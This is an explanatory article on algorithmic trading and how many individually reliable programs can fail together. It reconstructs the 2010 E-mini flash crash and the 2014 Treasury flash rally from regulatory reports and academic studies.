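# Algorithmic trading, flash crashes and the aggregate risk of many reliable programs

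## How trading by algorithm works and how it spread

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. Such programs spread through American share and futures markets from the 1980s onwards, and they now account for most of the volume in some of the world's largest markets. Firms test them before use, and on nearly every day they do what their designers intended. On a few days, however, prices in markets where many of these programs trade have collapsed and recovered within minutes, with no news to justify the fall. Traders call these events flash crashes, and the best known happened on 6 May 2010.

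These episodes raise the question of whether programs of any kind can fail together in large numbers even when each is reliable, meaning that it passes its own tests and does what its designers intended. The question matters for finance and now also for AI agents, which are systems that run on a learned model, usually a language model, and pursue a goal with little step-by-step human direction. The answer depends largely on how the programs interact, and in many markets they interact through an order book.

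### The order book

An order book is the list of waiting offers to buy and sell one thing, such as a share, a bond or a futures contract. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) cites an estimate that more than half of the world's financial markets use an electronic order book. A trader can add to the list with a limit order, which names a price and waits until somebody accepts it, or send a market order, which trades at once at the best prices waiting. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will take, and the spread is the gap between them.

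Most exchanges fill waiting orders by price-time priority, which means that the better price goes first and, at equal prices, the earlier order. Traders can therefore profit from being faster. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how this works for the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Everyone can see the prices and quantities waiting up to ten price steps above and below the last trade, but not who placed the orders, so a program cannot tell one very large seller from a hundred small ones.

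Suppose that buyers of a stock have placed the orders in the first two columns below, the lowest price any seller is asking is $100.02, and a fund sends a market order to sell 2,000 shares.

| Buyers' price | Shares waiting | Shares the fund sells | Shares the fund sells if every buyer first cuts to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| $99.99 | 300 | 300 | 60 |
| $99.98 | 700 | 700 | 140 |
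| $99.97 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| $99.90 | 1,500 | 0 | 300 |
| $99.50 | 6,000 | 0 | 1,200 |

In the third column the order clears three price levels and half of a fourth. The fund collects $199,968, or about $99.98 a share, and the bid ends three cents lower than it began. In the last column the fund sends the same order, but the buyers have already reduced theirs. The order runs through all six levels, the last 1,200 shares go for $99.50, and the price falls by 50 cents.

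### Liquidity, market makers and the links between markets

Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much, and market depth is the quantity waiting in the order book. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York track these measures for US government bonds, known as Treasuries. Michael Fleming's *How Has Treasury Market Liquidity Fared in 2025?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reports the spread, the depth at the best prices, and the price impact of each $100 million of net buying or selling, estimated from minute-by-minute data. All three worsened after the American tariff announcement of 2 April 2025, and depth fell to its lowest level since March 2023. They recovered after the government postponed most of the tariffs.

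According to Fleming, volatile prices lead market makers to widen their spreads and post less depth. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference. In the example above it might buy at $100.00 and sell at $100.02. The spread can be much smaller. A sample book for Microsoft shares in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) has a spread of 0.7 cents. Because the gain is so small, a market maker that fears holding shares while the price drops will offer less, or nothing. The shrinking of the book in the table's last column is therefore ordinary behaviour. Fleming found that the link between price impact and volatility in 2025 was in line with data going back to 2005. Some markets require certain firms to keep quoting, but Kirilenko and colleagues point out that the E-mini does not.

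Some orders, such as stop-loss orders, wait outside the book. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, and investors use it to cap a loss. Suppose an investor has one for 1,000 shares that triggers at $99.60. In the thick book, the fund's sale stays well above that price. In the thin book, the trades at $99.50 trigger the order, which adds another 1,000 shares for sale just after the fund's sale has filled the available buy orders.

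Arbitrage links one order book to another. The E-mini pays out in cash according to the value of the S&P 500 index when the contract expires. An exchange-traded fund holds the shares in the index, and its own shares trade all day. The future, the fund and the underlying shares are therefore three ways of owning nearly the same thing. If the future stands at 1,000 points while the fund's price corresponds to 1,002, a program can buy the future and sell the fund at the same moment. When the prices meet again, it has made two points, or $100 per E-mini contract at $50 a point, before costs. These trades close the gap, but they also spread selling from one market to another, because a sharp fall in the future makes it profitable to sell the fund or the shares. *All-to-All Trading in the U.S. Treasury Market* (Chaboud, Correia Golay and colleagues, 2025) links trading across several markets on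 ever shorter timescales to much faster transmission of information and risk.

### Kinds of program

A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares would rather not place a single order, which would fill at lower and lower prices. An execution algorithm splits the order into many small ones according to a rule. The consultancy Coalition Greenwich (2021) ranked the rules that investors in American shares used most in 2020. Implementation shortfall came first, with 20% of algorithmic volume. It balances the price impact of selling fast against the risk that the price moves while the program waits. Second was the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which aims to match the average price of all the day's trades. Third was "dark only", which trades solely in venues that do not display waiting orders.

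Another rule is to sell a fixed percentage of the rest of the market's trading volume. The large seller of 6 May 2010 used a program of this sort. At 10%, such a program sells 1,000 contracts after a minute in which the market traded 10,000, and 5,000 after a minute in which it traded 50,000. This is sensible if heavy volume means there are many willing buyers, but volume also rises when everybody wants to sell.

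High-frequency traders are firms or accounts that trade very often and very fast for their own profit, and that hold only small positions for short times. This is a working definition; American law has none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016). Many high-frequency traders are market makers. The authorities in the Treasury market call such firms principal trading firms. Chaboud and colleagues write that these firms differ from the banks that used to dominate that market in that they typically end the day with little net exposure, have few lasting client relationships and often need less capital. These automated market makers are now the largest suppliers of liquidity in the Treasury market's central limit order books (CLOBs), and they earn nearly $300 million a year from supplying it, according to Coalition Greenwich's *The evolution of the U.S.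 Treasury CLOB*.

Other high-frequency strategies take liquidity. The Congressional Research Service counts market making and arbitrage among passive strategies, and separates these from aggressive ones that try to anticipate other people's orders or set off a price move. One account can do both. Kirilenko and colleagues studied E-mini trading second by second in early May 2010. The slower accounts, classed as Market Makers, tended to buy as the price fell, as textbook models predict. High Frequency Traders tended to buy as it rose. On the three days before the crash, when they were net buyers in one second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. Most likely, they were quick to buy at offers that slower traders had not yet updated. Even so, such fast intermediaries do not simply support the price by buying as it falls.

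Trend-following programs buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, a strategy that profits if the move continues. Some programs send the same orders for other reasons. Portfolio insurance, popular in the 1980s, aimed to limit an investor's loss by selling index futures as the market fell. Both kinds of trading add to the move under way.

### How far the programs have spread

In the 1980s a program might generate the orders for a whole basket of shares, but people on the exchange floor still did much of the matching. Electronic order books later automated that work. According to Coalition Greenwich, the first for Treasuries, eSpeed, opened in 1996, and its rival BrokerTec opened in 1999. CME introduced the E-mini futures contract in 1997. Estimates of algorithmic trading's share of volume are hard to compare, because some are based on the type of firm, others on how the order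 was generated, and others only on whether the trade was electronic.

The most commonly cited figures for American shares measure high-frequency trading. The research firm TABB Group estimated it at 61% of shares traded in 2009 and later at 51%. WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* cited the lower figure alongside a newspaper's claim of 70% from the same week. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service gave roughly 55% for the United States and about 40% for Europe, while WatersTechnology elsewhere gives a range of 24% to 43% for Europe. For 2025, Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined* puts non-bank market makers and high-frequency firms together at close to 45% of American volume.

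The 2025 figure covers a different category from the earlier ones, and total trading has grown, so these numbers do not show that machines are trading less. Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) reports a record 17.6 billion shares a day, up 44.6% in a year, with just over half traded off the exchanges. The high-frequency figures also exclude the execution algorithms of ordinary investors. Coalition Greenwich found that trading desks at investing institutions sent nearly 40% of their orders in shares through algorithms as they went into 2026.

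The futures figures come closest to measuring algorithmic trading itself. Haynes and Roberts, two analysts at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, used CME transaction records that show whether an automated system or a person entered each order (*Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, 2019).

| CME futures on | Automated share of volume, Nov 2014 to Oct 2016 | Automated share of volume, Nov 2016 to Oct 2018 |
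|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Farm products | 48.5% | 55.5% |

The slowest adopters were catching up, and most of the growth came from trades with a program on both sides. But trading in one big contract, on the Nasdaq 100 index, became more manual. Automated traders also reversed positions much faster, often within a minute of opening them.

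In currencies outside the futures exchanges, people have mostly counted something weaker. BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' own bank, reports that 59% of trading in April 2025 was electronic, virtually the same as in the previous survey three years earlier. A dealer who clicks on a price counts as electronic, so that number says little about how much of the trading programs decide. Dealers match more than 80% of customers' trades inside their own firms, and anonymous venues, where the order books are, handled only 10% of turnover in the same survey, according to The Full FX's *A More Electronic FX Market?*

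Estimates of principal trading firms' share of Treasury trading differ mostly because they cover different parts of the market. According to an earlier post on Liberty Street Economics, these firms gained access to the dealers' electronic platforms in 2003 and 2004, and on ordinary days in April 2014 they accounted for 47% to 56% of trading there, depending on the bond. The Federal Reserve (2018) estimated 62% for the year to July 2018, though it had to assume how much of the anonymous "customer" volume belonged to such firms. A reporting rule then required the platforms to name them, and the Federal Reserve's *Principal Trading Firm Activity in Treasury Cash Markets* (2020) reported a measured share of 61% between April and December 2019. That figure covers only electronic trading among dealers and these firms. Across the whole Treasury market, the Federal Reserve's accompanying data put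 their share at 21%, against 54% for dealers and 25% for investors.

People still do much of this trading by voice. The DESK's *US Treasury e-trading declined in 2025* (2025) reports that the electronic share of Treasury volume fell four points to 55% in 2025 because traders arranged more complicated packages by telephone. By May 2026 the electronic share of dealers' trades with clients had recovered to 59%, according to Coalition Greenwich. But the programs matter more than a share of 21% suggests, because dealers and investors elsewhere still treat the order book's price as the current one.

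### What a test of one program covers

A component test tests one program on its own and takes the rest of the market as given. Trading firms commonly begin with a historical replay, in which they feed the program recorded prices and orders from past days and see what it would have done. A replay can reveal a bug, an excessive position, or a strategy that loses money, but not how other traders would have responded. In the example above, the recording doesn't include the sale of 2,000 shares, so the orders to buy 500 shares at $100.00 are still there a moment later, and the program can sell to the same buyers again. Careful firms correct for this with a price impact formula fitted to past trades, which works well for sizes and conditions like those in the data. The formula doesn't account for rival programs, so if ten firms replay the same day, all ten programs sell to the same buyers of those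 500 shares.

Exchanges also let members connect to a test copy of the trading system, where a firm checks that its orders arrive in the right format, that cancellations work, and that its program recovers from a broken connection. The other traders there are scripts or programs under test, with no money at stake, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a real market behaves under stress.

Order limits still apply after testing ends. They cap the size of an order, its distance from the last price, the total position and the loss, and a final switch cancels all open orders. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper commissioned by the trading firm Knight Capital, warned that systemic risk, the risk that a whole market fails, can arise when thinly capitalised brokers let electronic traders trade under the brokers' names without adequate controls of this kind. Regulators have since made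 some of these controls compulsory.

But the limits also assume that the market can do without the program. For a market maker, the safe state is to cancel its orders and stop, and its program passes the test if it does so. One market maker can leave without anyone noticing, but if most of them hit their limits in the same second, the order book thins out as in the last column of the table.

Even within a single firm, programs can interact in ways that testing each one separately would miss. A firm may run several independent algorithms on one anonymous order book, and occasionally one algorithm's bid matches another's offer, so the firm trades with itself. In the Federal Reserve's 2020 measurement, such self-trading made up 5.4% of electronic trading between dealers and principal trading firms, nearly all of it by the principal trading firms. It is generally inadvertent and, judging by these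 figures, more a nuisance than a danger. The share had barely changed since 2014, when official investigators put it at 5.6% on ordinary days.

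## The crash of 6 May 2010, reconstructed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained either move. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that anybody who looked only at the day's opening and closing prices would have missed the crash.

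Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated the crash together. They released preliminary findings on 18 May, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Their final report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), followed on 30 September. Most later explanations challenge this joint report, which presents the staffs' conclusions; the two commissions expressed no view on them. The staffs drew part of their E-mini narrative from an early version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, so agreement between the two works is weaker confirmation than agreement between researchers working separately.

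### From 2:32 to 3:08

Markets had been nervous since the morning, which Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, blamed in *Crash Cart* on economic news from Europe. He wrote that by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers. According to the staffs' summary, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time to hedge shares it already owned. The group was later identified as Waddell & Reed. No trader had changed its net position in the E-mini by so much in one day since the start of the year.

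The group used an execution algorithm that was set to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute. It had no instructions about price or how long the sale should take.

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, as did arbitrage programs and investors who meant to keep them. The arbitrage programs passed part of the selling on to the stock market by selling individual S&P 500 shares and SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the index.

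At about 2:42 the decline steepened, and over the next three and a half minutes the E-mini lost nearly 5%, according to Aldrich and colleagues. In the worst stretch, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had before, according to the staffs' figures reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. In remarks published in Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, called this back-and-forth trading "hot potato volume", his economists' term. He argued that large volume on a volatile day is a poor sign of liquidity, because the buyers in those trades would not hold the contracts for more than a few seconds.

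By 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Their value had dropped from $6 billion to $58 million. The thinned book in the earlier example kept a fifth of its orders, so the real one was far thinner.

At that second, CME's system paused trading in the E-mini. A safeguard called Stop Logic checks whether stop-loss orders, triggered one after another in a thin book, would move the price outside a set range. For the E-mini, the range was six index points either way, or about half a percent. When the safeguard trips, the system blocks the trades and enters a "reserve state". Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, but nothing executes until an auction sets a new starting price, as it does each morning. The pause lasted 5 to 20 seconds depending on the contract, and 5 seconds for the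 E-mini. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to climb.

The worst prices in single shares came after that. Sell orders in some shares and exchange-traded funds, many of them stop-loss orders from small investors, arrived when few serious buyers were left. Accenture, a consultancy, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. One Apple share sold for almost $100,000. Prices like these came from "stub quotes", orders that market makers post far from the market price to meet a duty to quote, without expecting anyone to trade on them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. By 3:08 the E-mini was back close to its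 level before the drop.

### A rule that sells faster when others do

A volume-following rule works badly alongside hot potato trading, because each time a contract passes from one fast intermediary to another it counts as volume, even though no new buyer has appeared.

Suppose, for illustration, that other trading in the E-mini is steady at 10,000 contracts a minute, and that a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells changes hands several times within the minute before reaching a buyer who keeps it. The table gives the program's sales for three cases.

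| Minute | Each contract changes hands 2 times | 6 times | 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,062 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 1,091 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 6 | 1,098 | 1,908 | 6,602 |

If each contract the program sells changes hands twice, its sales settle about a fifth above their starting level. If each changes hands twelve times, every contract sold adds 1.08 contracts (9% of 12) to the program's sales a minute later, so the selling accelerates until the order runs out. The threshold for acceleration is just over eleven changes of hands.

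The real volumes did climb steeply. CME Group published these five-minute totals for the E-mini; the last column is arithmetic.

| New York time | Contracts traded | 9% of that volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 to 2:35 | 73,880 | 6,649 |
| 2:35 to 2:40 | 161,723 | 14,555 |
| 2:40 to 2:45 | 247,653 | 22,289 |
| 2:45 to 2:50 | 276,094 | 24,848 |
| 2:50 to 2:55 | 205,188 | 18,467 |
| 2:55 to 3:00 | 112,800 | 10,152 |

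By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, a little under 8% of the volume since 2:32. One would expect a rule based on the previous minute's volume to fall short of 9% while volume was rising.

It is less clear that the program's own sales caused the rise. Kirilenko and colleagues found that fast and slow intermediaries accounted for just under 38% of the day's volume. If only these accounts passed contracts on, a contract changed hands about 1.6 times on its way from one investor to the next. The same arithmetic gives about two times even for the worst fifteen seconds, when high-frequency traders made up 49% of volume. Other traders also pass contracts on, so the true numbers are somewhat higher, but nothing suggests they reach eleven. The loop was therefore real but probably modest. The rule did more harm by speeding up the seller's program when everyone else rushed to trade,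 so that it was selling more than three times as fast just when the bids were disappearing.

Waddell & Reed denied that it had done any damage. In a statement carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm argued that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily and that the E-mini had rallied while it was selling.

Both arguments have some merit. According to Kyle and Obizhaeva's *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023), the order came to about 1.5% of an average day's volume. On the usual assumption that selling 1% of a market's value lowers the price by 1%, the sale should have lowered the price by 0.03%. They think this assumption badly understates price impact in very active markets. In their theory, time in each market passes at a rate set by trading, and it passes about 225 times faster in the whole stock market than in a less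 liquid individual stock. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is therefore comparable to selling 5% of a stock's daily volume every day for 225 days. Their formula, fitted to some 400,000 large orders in American shares from 2001 to 2005, predicts a fall of 0.61% for the sale of 6 May, when the price actually fell by 5.12%.

So a formula that allows for twenty times the usual impact still explains only about an eighth of the drop. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the unusual speed of the selling may have magnified its temporary effect, and their formula leaves out speed and the fragile state of the market. The firm's remark about the rally supports the idea that the market's fragility mattered. Some 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45, and the program sold them by the same rule, in even heavier volume, while the price was rising. Selling at 9% of volume was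 evidently not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned to the order book.

### Sixteen accounts that kept to their habits

The best evidence on what the fast programs did comes from Kirilenko and colleagues, who had the exchange's audit trail for 3 to 6 May. It recorded every E-mini transaction and the accounts on both sides. More than 15,000 accounts traded over those days. The E-mini has no formal titles such as market maker, so the researchers sorted the accounts by behaviour.

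The researchers classified an account as an intermediary if it met three criteria over the three days before the crash. It traded at least 10 contracts on one of those days. Its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume. During the day, its position typically differed from its closing position by no more than 0.5% of its volume. The researchers called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. Accounts kept these labels on 6 May even if they traded differently that day, so any change in their behaviour would still show up within their original category.

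| | High Frequency Traders | Market Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume, 3 to 5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest net position of the whole group | about 4,000 contracts | 1,500 contracts |
| Link between prices and positions while the price fell | no significant change | changed |

The last row comes from a regression. For every second of the first three days, the researchers related the change in a group's position to the change in the second before, the size of its existing position, and the price changes of that second and the previous twenty. They then let each relationship take a different value during the price fall, between 2:32 and 2:45:28 on 6 May. For the High Frequency Traders, only one of about two dozen values differed significantly, which is roughly what chance would produce. For the Market Makers, the overall pattern changed, and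 some did not trade at all that day.

Engineers looking for a faulty component look for one that behaved differently on the day of the failure. The 16 fastest accounts showed no clear change in behaviour on 6 May. A component test built on data from 3 to 5 May would have correctly passed their programs as individually reliable, and an alarm that watched each account for unusual behaviour would probably not have flagged them either.

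During the decline, accounts building up large one-way positions sold 33,944 more contracts than similar accounts bought. The two groups of intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts. Theories in which market makers can carry only so much risk predict such a limit, and it is prudent for each firm. But somebody else had to take the remaining contracts, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that most went to traders who were probably selling shares at the same time to offset these purchases.

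Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, using orders that traded at once. The price fell sharply as they sold. Over the four days, an average of roughly 500 contracts waited at the best price, so on a normal morning selling 2,000 contracts would have lowered the price by perhaps four steps, or about a tenth of a percent. At 2:45:28, buyers' orders in the entire book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts.

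This evidence has a serious gap because Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on transactions and could not see orders that never traded. If a fast program had cancelled half its waiting bids at 2:44, the audit trail would not show it directly, and the disappearance of bids is what most needs explaining. The falling phase also lasted only 808 seconds, which is little time to detect a change in behavior. The finding is good evidence that none of the 16 programs malfunctioned, but weaker evidence about whether they helped to empty the order book.

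### When the E-mini and its twin came apart

According to the joint report, arbitrage spread the fall from the futures market to the share market. The finance professors Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) that the breakdown of arbitrage mattered more. Dozens of venues trade the same American shares or close substitutes for them. On an ordinary day, a large seller in one venue is in effect selling to buyers in all of them, because arbitrage programs buy from the seller and resell elsewhere. If those programs stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in that venue, and the price has to fall much further to attract enough of them.

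To test this, they measured how far quotes for the same thing differed between venues. Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that the differences became abnormally large seconds before the crash, both between the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 index shares that fell hardest. Quotes for 3M shares on one exchange, BATS, drifted away from those on the others just before the plunge. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares in which the links failed first were also the first to crash.

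The argument depends mostly on timing. Quotes also drift apart when prices move faster than arbitrage programs can follow, and then the gap is a symptom of the crash. That explanation is harder to defend here because the gaps opened first, although only by a few seconds, and Menkveld and Yueshen themselves call the evidence "suggestive". Their account doesn't really contradict the official one. The arbitrage programs seem to have passed a lot of selling to the share market early on and then withdrawn. The regulators' staffs also wrote that arbitrageurs were perhaps unable or unwilling to supply enough bids in the final seconds.

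At its widest, the gap let traders buy the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers of SPY were offering for nearly the same thing. The fund's program sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the links failed, and because its rule ignored price, it kept selling the cheaper E-mini. INSEAD Knowledge estimates from the seller's own trading records that the gap cost the fund an extra $98.6 million to $229.8 million on an order worth about $4.1 billion.

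Menkveld and Yueshen propose tracking these gaps as an early warning. It would be useful only if it rarely gave false alarms, and data from one crash can't show how often it would give them.

### Passive orders and toxic flow

Nanex, a company that sells market data, disputed the official account more directly. It argued that the fund's program only posted offers for buyers to accept, never sent an order that would trade at once, and so could not have used up the bids.

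Kirilenko and colleagues compare the claim that the program was entirely passive with a finding from Menkveld and Yueshen, who had obtained the fund's order records from Waddell & Reed. Half of the fund's sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which is fairly decisive evidence against the claim. Half the orders may still have waited for a buyer, in which case the program sold less aggressively than its critics implied. But even a waiting sell order can do harm, because it takes up buying that would otherwise have gone to other sellers, and other programs can see it in the order book.

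*The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011), by David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, makes a separate argument that starts hours before the sale. It is based on order-flow toxicity, the danger a market maker faces when it trades with people who know more than it does. If nearly all incoming orders are sales, a market maker soon holds a falling asset, and it does best to stop buying. Their measure, called VPIN, divides trading into buckets of equal volume and takes the gap between buying and selling in each one. In a bucket of 40,000 contracts with 30,000 sales and 10,000 purchases, the gap is 20,000, or half the bucket. VPIN is the average of that fraction over recent buckets. Easley and his co-authors found that it was abnormally high in the hours before the crash, and they concluded that market makers had good reason to leave.

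Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They calculated that VPIN reached its record high only after the crash. They also argued that much of its apparent power to predict volatility came from a mechanical link with trading volume, which is high in turbulent markets anyway. Their objection weakens the case for using VPIN as a warning signal, but market makers may well still have withdrawn because the selling was so one-sided. Showing that would require knowing what each program was reacting to.

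### The trader in London

In 2015, American prosecutors and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London for his own account, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. According to the charges, he kept large sell orders in the E-mini book several price steps above the market and moved them as the price moved. An expert for the CFTC calculated that the resulting imbalance in the book had lowered prices.

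Aldrich and colleagues tested that mechanism with the full E-mini order book, recorded to the millisecond and ten price steps deep on each side. They found a heavy surplus of sell orders deep in the book in the hour before the crash, where Sarao's orders would have been. But when they compared such imbalances with later prices on a variety of sample days, they found little or no connection, and any effect was tiny. They concluded that Sarao's orders were probably not necessary for the crash, and argued that nobody could have foreseen such an effect even if his orders had contributed. In their view, the market's unsettled state and the size and manner of the Waddell & Reed sale were together sufficient to cause the crash.

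This is strong evidence about the average effect of deep orders but weaker evidence about one exceptional afternoon. Aldrich and colleagues concede that no later analysis could rule the mechanism out if some programs were searching for imbalances deep in the book and what they found drove slower traders out. If one man's relatively small trading could cause such a crash, as the government's theory implies, modern share markets would be alarmingly fragile.

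Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, but the plea did not establish how much of the fall his conduct caused.

### Did five seconds stop it?

The recovery began almost as soon as the E-mini reopened, so the regulators' staffs and others have credited the pause with ending the crash. This is plausible because for five seconds no sale could push the price lower, and anyone who thought the E-mini was cheap had time to enter a bid. The behavior of the 16 fast accounts also fits this explanation. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the link between these accounts' positions and prices was stable as prices fell but shifted as they recovered, with seven of the estimated values changing significantly.

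Aldrich and colleagues noticed a problem with trade reporting at nearly the same time. American exchanges report their share trades to a common data feed, and as the crash began, reports of SPY trades started to arrive late. The delay grew to 90 seconds, at which point the rules then in force required the trades to be labelled as late. The recovery followed immediately. Traders who had been receiving old prices labelled as new may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the feed, and may have returned once the labels exposed the problem.

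The paper describes this idea as preliminary. The delay may have been a by-product of frantic trading. The pause may have been needed before the feed could be corrected, which would make it necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. The two candidate causes came so close together that we can't separate their effects from a single recovery.

The pause in E-mini trading applied to one contract on one exchange and did not halt trading in individual shares. More than three minutes after the E-mini reopened, when its price was already rising, Accenture's share price fell to one cent. Within months the SEC and the exchanges began a trial of trading halts for individual shares.

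### The limits of a single case

Aldrich and colleagues explain why it is so hard to show what caused the crash. Nobody can rerun the afternoon, and researchers do not have the trading programs' specifications, so they have to infer the rules from behaviour. Several possible causes were also present together and probably affected one another. Chilton's verdict that "there was no one culprit" is the kind of conclusion such evidence allows, and it is also convenient for regulators and exchanges.

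Aldrich and colleagues compared the day of the crash with 9 August 2011, when CME handled more electronic messages than on any previous day. Investors were under similar strain on both days, and the E-mini followed much the same path between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m., apart from the sudden drop and rebound in 2010. Message traffic around the 2010 crash was high but less extreme, which counts against the idea that heavy message traffic was enough to bring the market down. The comparison doesn't identify which of the other differences between the two days was decisive.

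Reconstructing a crash can establish what traders did, and those facts can rule out some explanations. The seller's records refute the claim that its program only waited for buyers, and the audit trail makes a sudden malfunction among the fastest accounts unlikely. But a reconstruction does not show how often a given combination of conditions leads to a crash. To know whether a large volume-following order in a thin market is dangerous, one would have to count the times when a similar order met a similar market and nothing happened, and nobody publishes reports on those cases. Kyle and Obizhaeva had the same difficulty in their study. They could use only five crashes because the size of the selling had become public only for those five.

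## Other market breaks in which programs took part

Comparing a crash with others that lacked some of its features can help narrow down which features mattered. Official bodies have reconstructed several breaks since 2010 in markets where programs do much of the trading. In the first three cases below, investigators identified no single order comparable to Waddell & Reed's, and in the first the price rose sharply.

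### Treasuries, 15 October 2014

At 9:33 a.m. New York time, the yield on the ten-year Treasury note was 2.02%. By 9:39 it had fallen to 1.86%, and by 9:45 it was back to 1.99%. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so this was a flash crash in reverse, in which the price jumped by about 1.4% and then lost most of the gain.

U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), by staff from five American agencies, found that the 10-year Treasury yield ranged over 37 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on October 15, 2014. That is a large move for what is probably the world's most liquid bond market. The yield had covered a wider range on only three days since 1998, each time because of a major policy announcement.

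The only notable news on 15 October came at 8:30, when retail sales were slightly weaker than economists expected. Judging by the previous two years, a surprise of that size should have lowered the yield by about 2 basis points, but it fell by 11 in 25 minutes. Many funds had borrowed to bet on rising rates, and closing those bets meant buying bonds, which probably explains part of the overreaction. It doesn't explain the twelve-minute spike an hour later, because no group of traders changed its net position much during that time.

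By then the order book was thin, with market depth in the ten-year note between 9:30 and 9:45 at about 20% of its average for that time of day. Near the start of the spike, two market orders bought 3,000 and 2,100 ten-year futures contracts, with face values of $300 million and $210 million. Orders this large were common on other days and seldom moved prices much, but this time new offers did not fully replace the ones these orders used up.

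Principal trading firms accounted for 73.5% of trading in the ten-year note as its price rose, compared with just over half for the whole day. Some of their algorithms kept offering to sell as the price climbed, as market makers do, while others bought aggressively, with orders that traded at once. The staffs checked each algorithm and found that most of the aggressive purchases increased the buyer's existing exposure, so they were not hedges by market makers buying back some of what they had sold. The firms' sales and purchases roughly cancelled out, so their total position barely changed.

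The two main suppliers of liquidity protected themselves in different ways. Principal trading firms kept their spreads tight but offered much smaller quantities, while banks widened their spreads and at times withdrew nearly all their offers to sell. Both responses are ordinary risk management, but they reduced how much a buyer could buy near the current price.

Programs also affected each other through the exchange's computers. At about 9:34 a few firms that hardly traded that day cancelled very many futures orders far from the market price. Messages arrived at up to 40 per millisecond and slowed the matching engine, the system that pairs buyers with sellers. The cancelled orders were too far from the market price to move it, but some programs monitor the engine's delay and change their behaviour when it grows. The U.S. Treasury also reports that during the rise firms' trades with themselves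 made up 14.9% of volume in the ten-year note, about three times the usual share. These self-trades accounted for close to a fifth of the surplus of buyer-initiated trades. Part of the apparent buying pressure therefore came from algorithms accepting offers from other algorithms at the same firm, though the staffs could not tell whether this moved the price.

The turn at 9:39 is harder to explain. As in the E-mini, traders can see only the ten nearest price steps on each side of the book. As the price climbed, some large sell orders already placed at higher prices in the thirty-year contract came into view, and the price then reversed. Most of those orders never traded. Programs that track the balance of buy and sell orders may have taken them as a signal to sell. The timing fits this explanation, but it is only one event, and research on deep orders in the E-mini found that they had little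 or no effect on average.

Nobody halted trading, and the platforms cancelled no trades. The price passed through every level on the way up and down. The staffs found no trading error and very few stop-loss orders. They identified no single cause, and market depth took about a week to return to normal, according to BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), which compares the two episodes.

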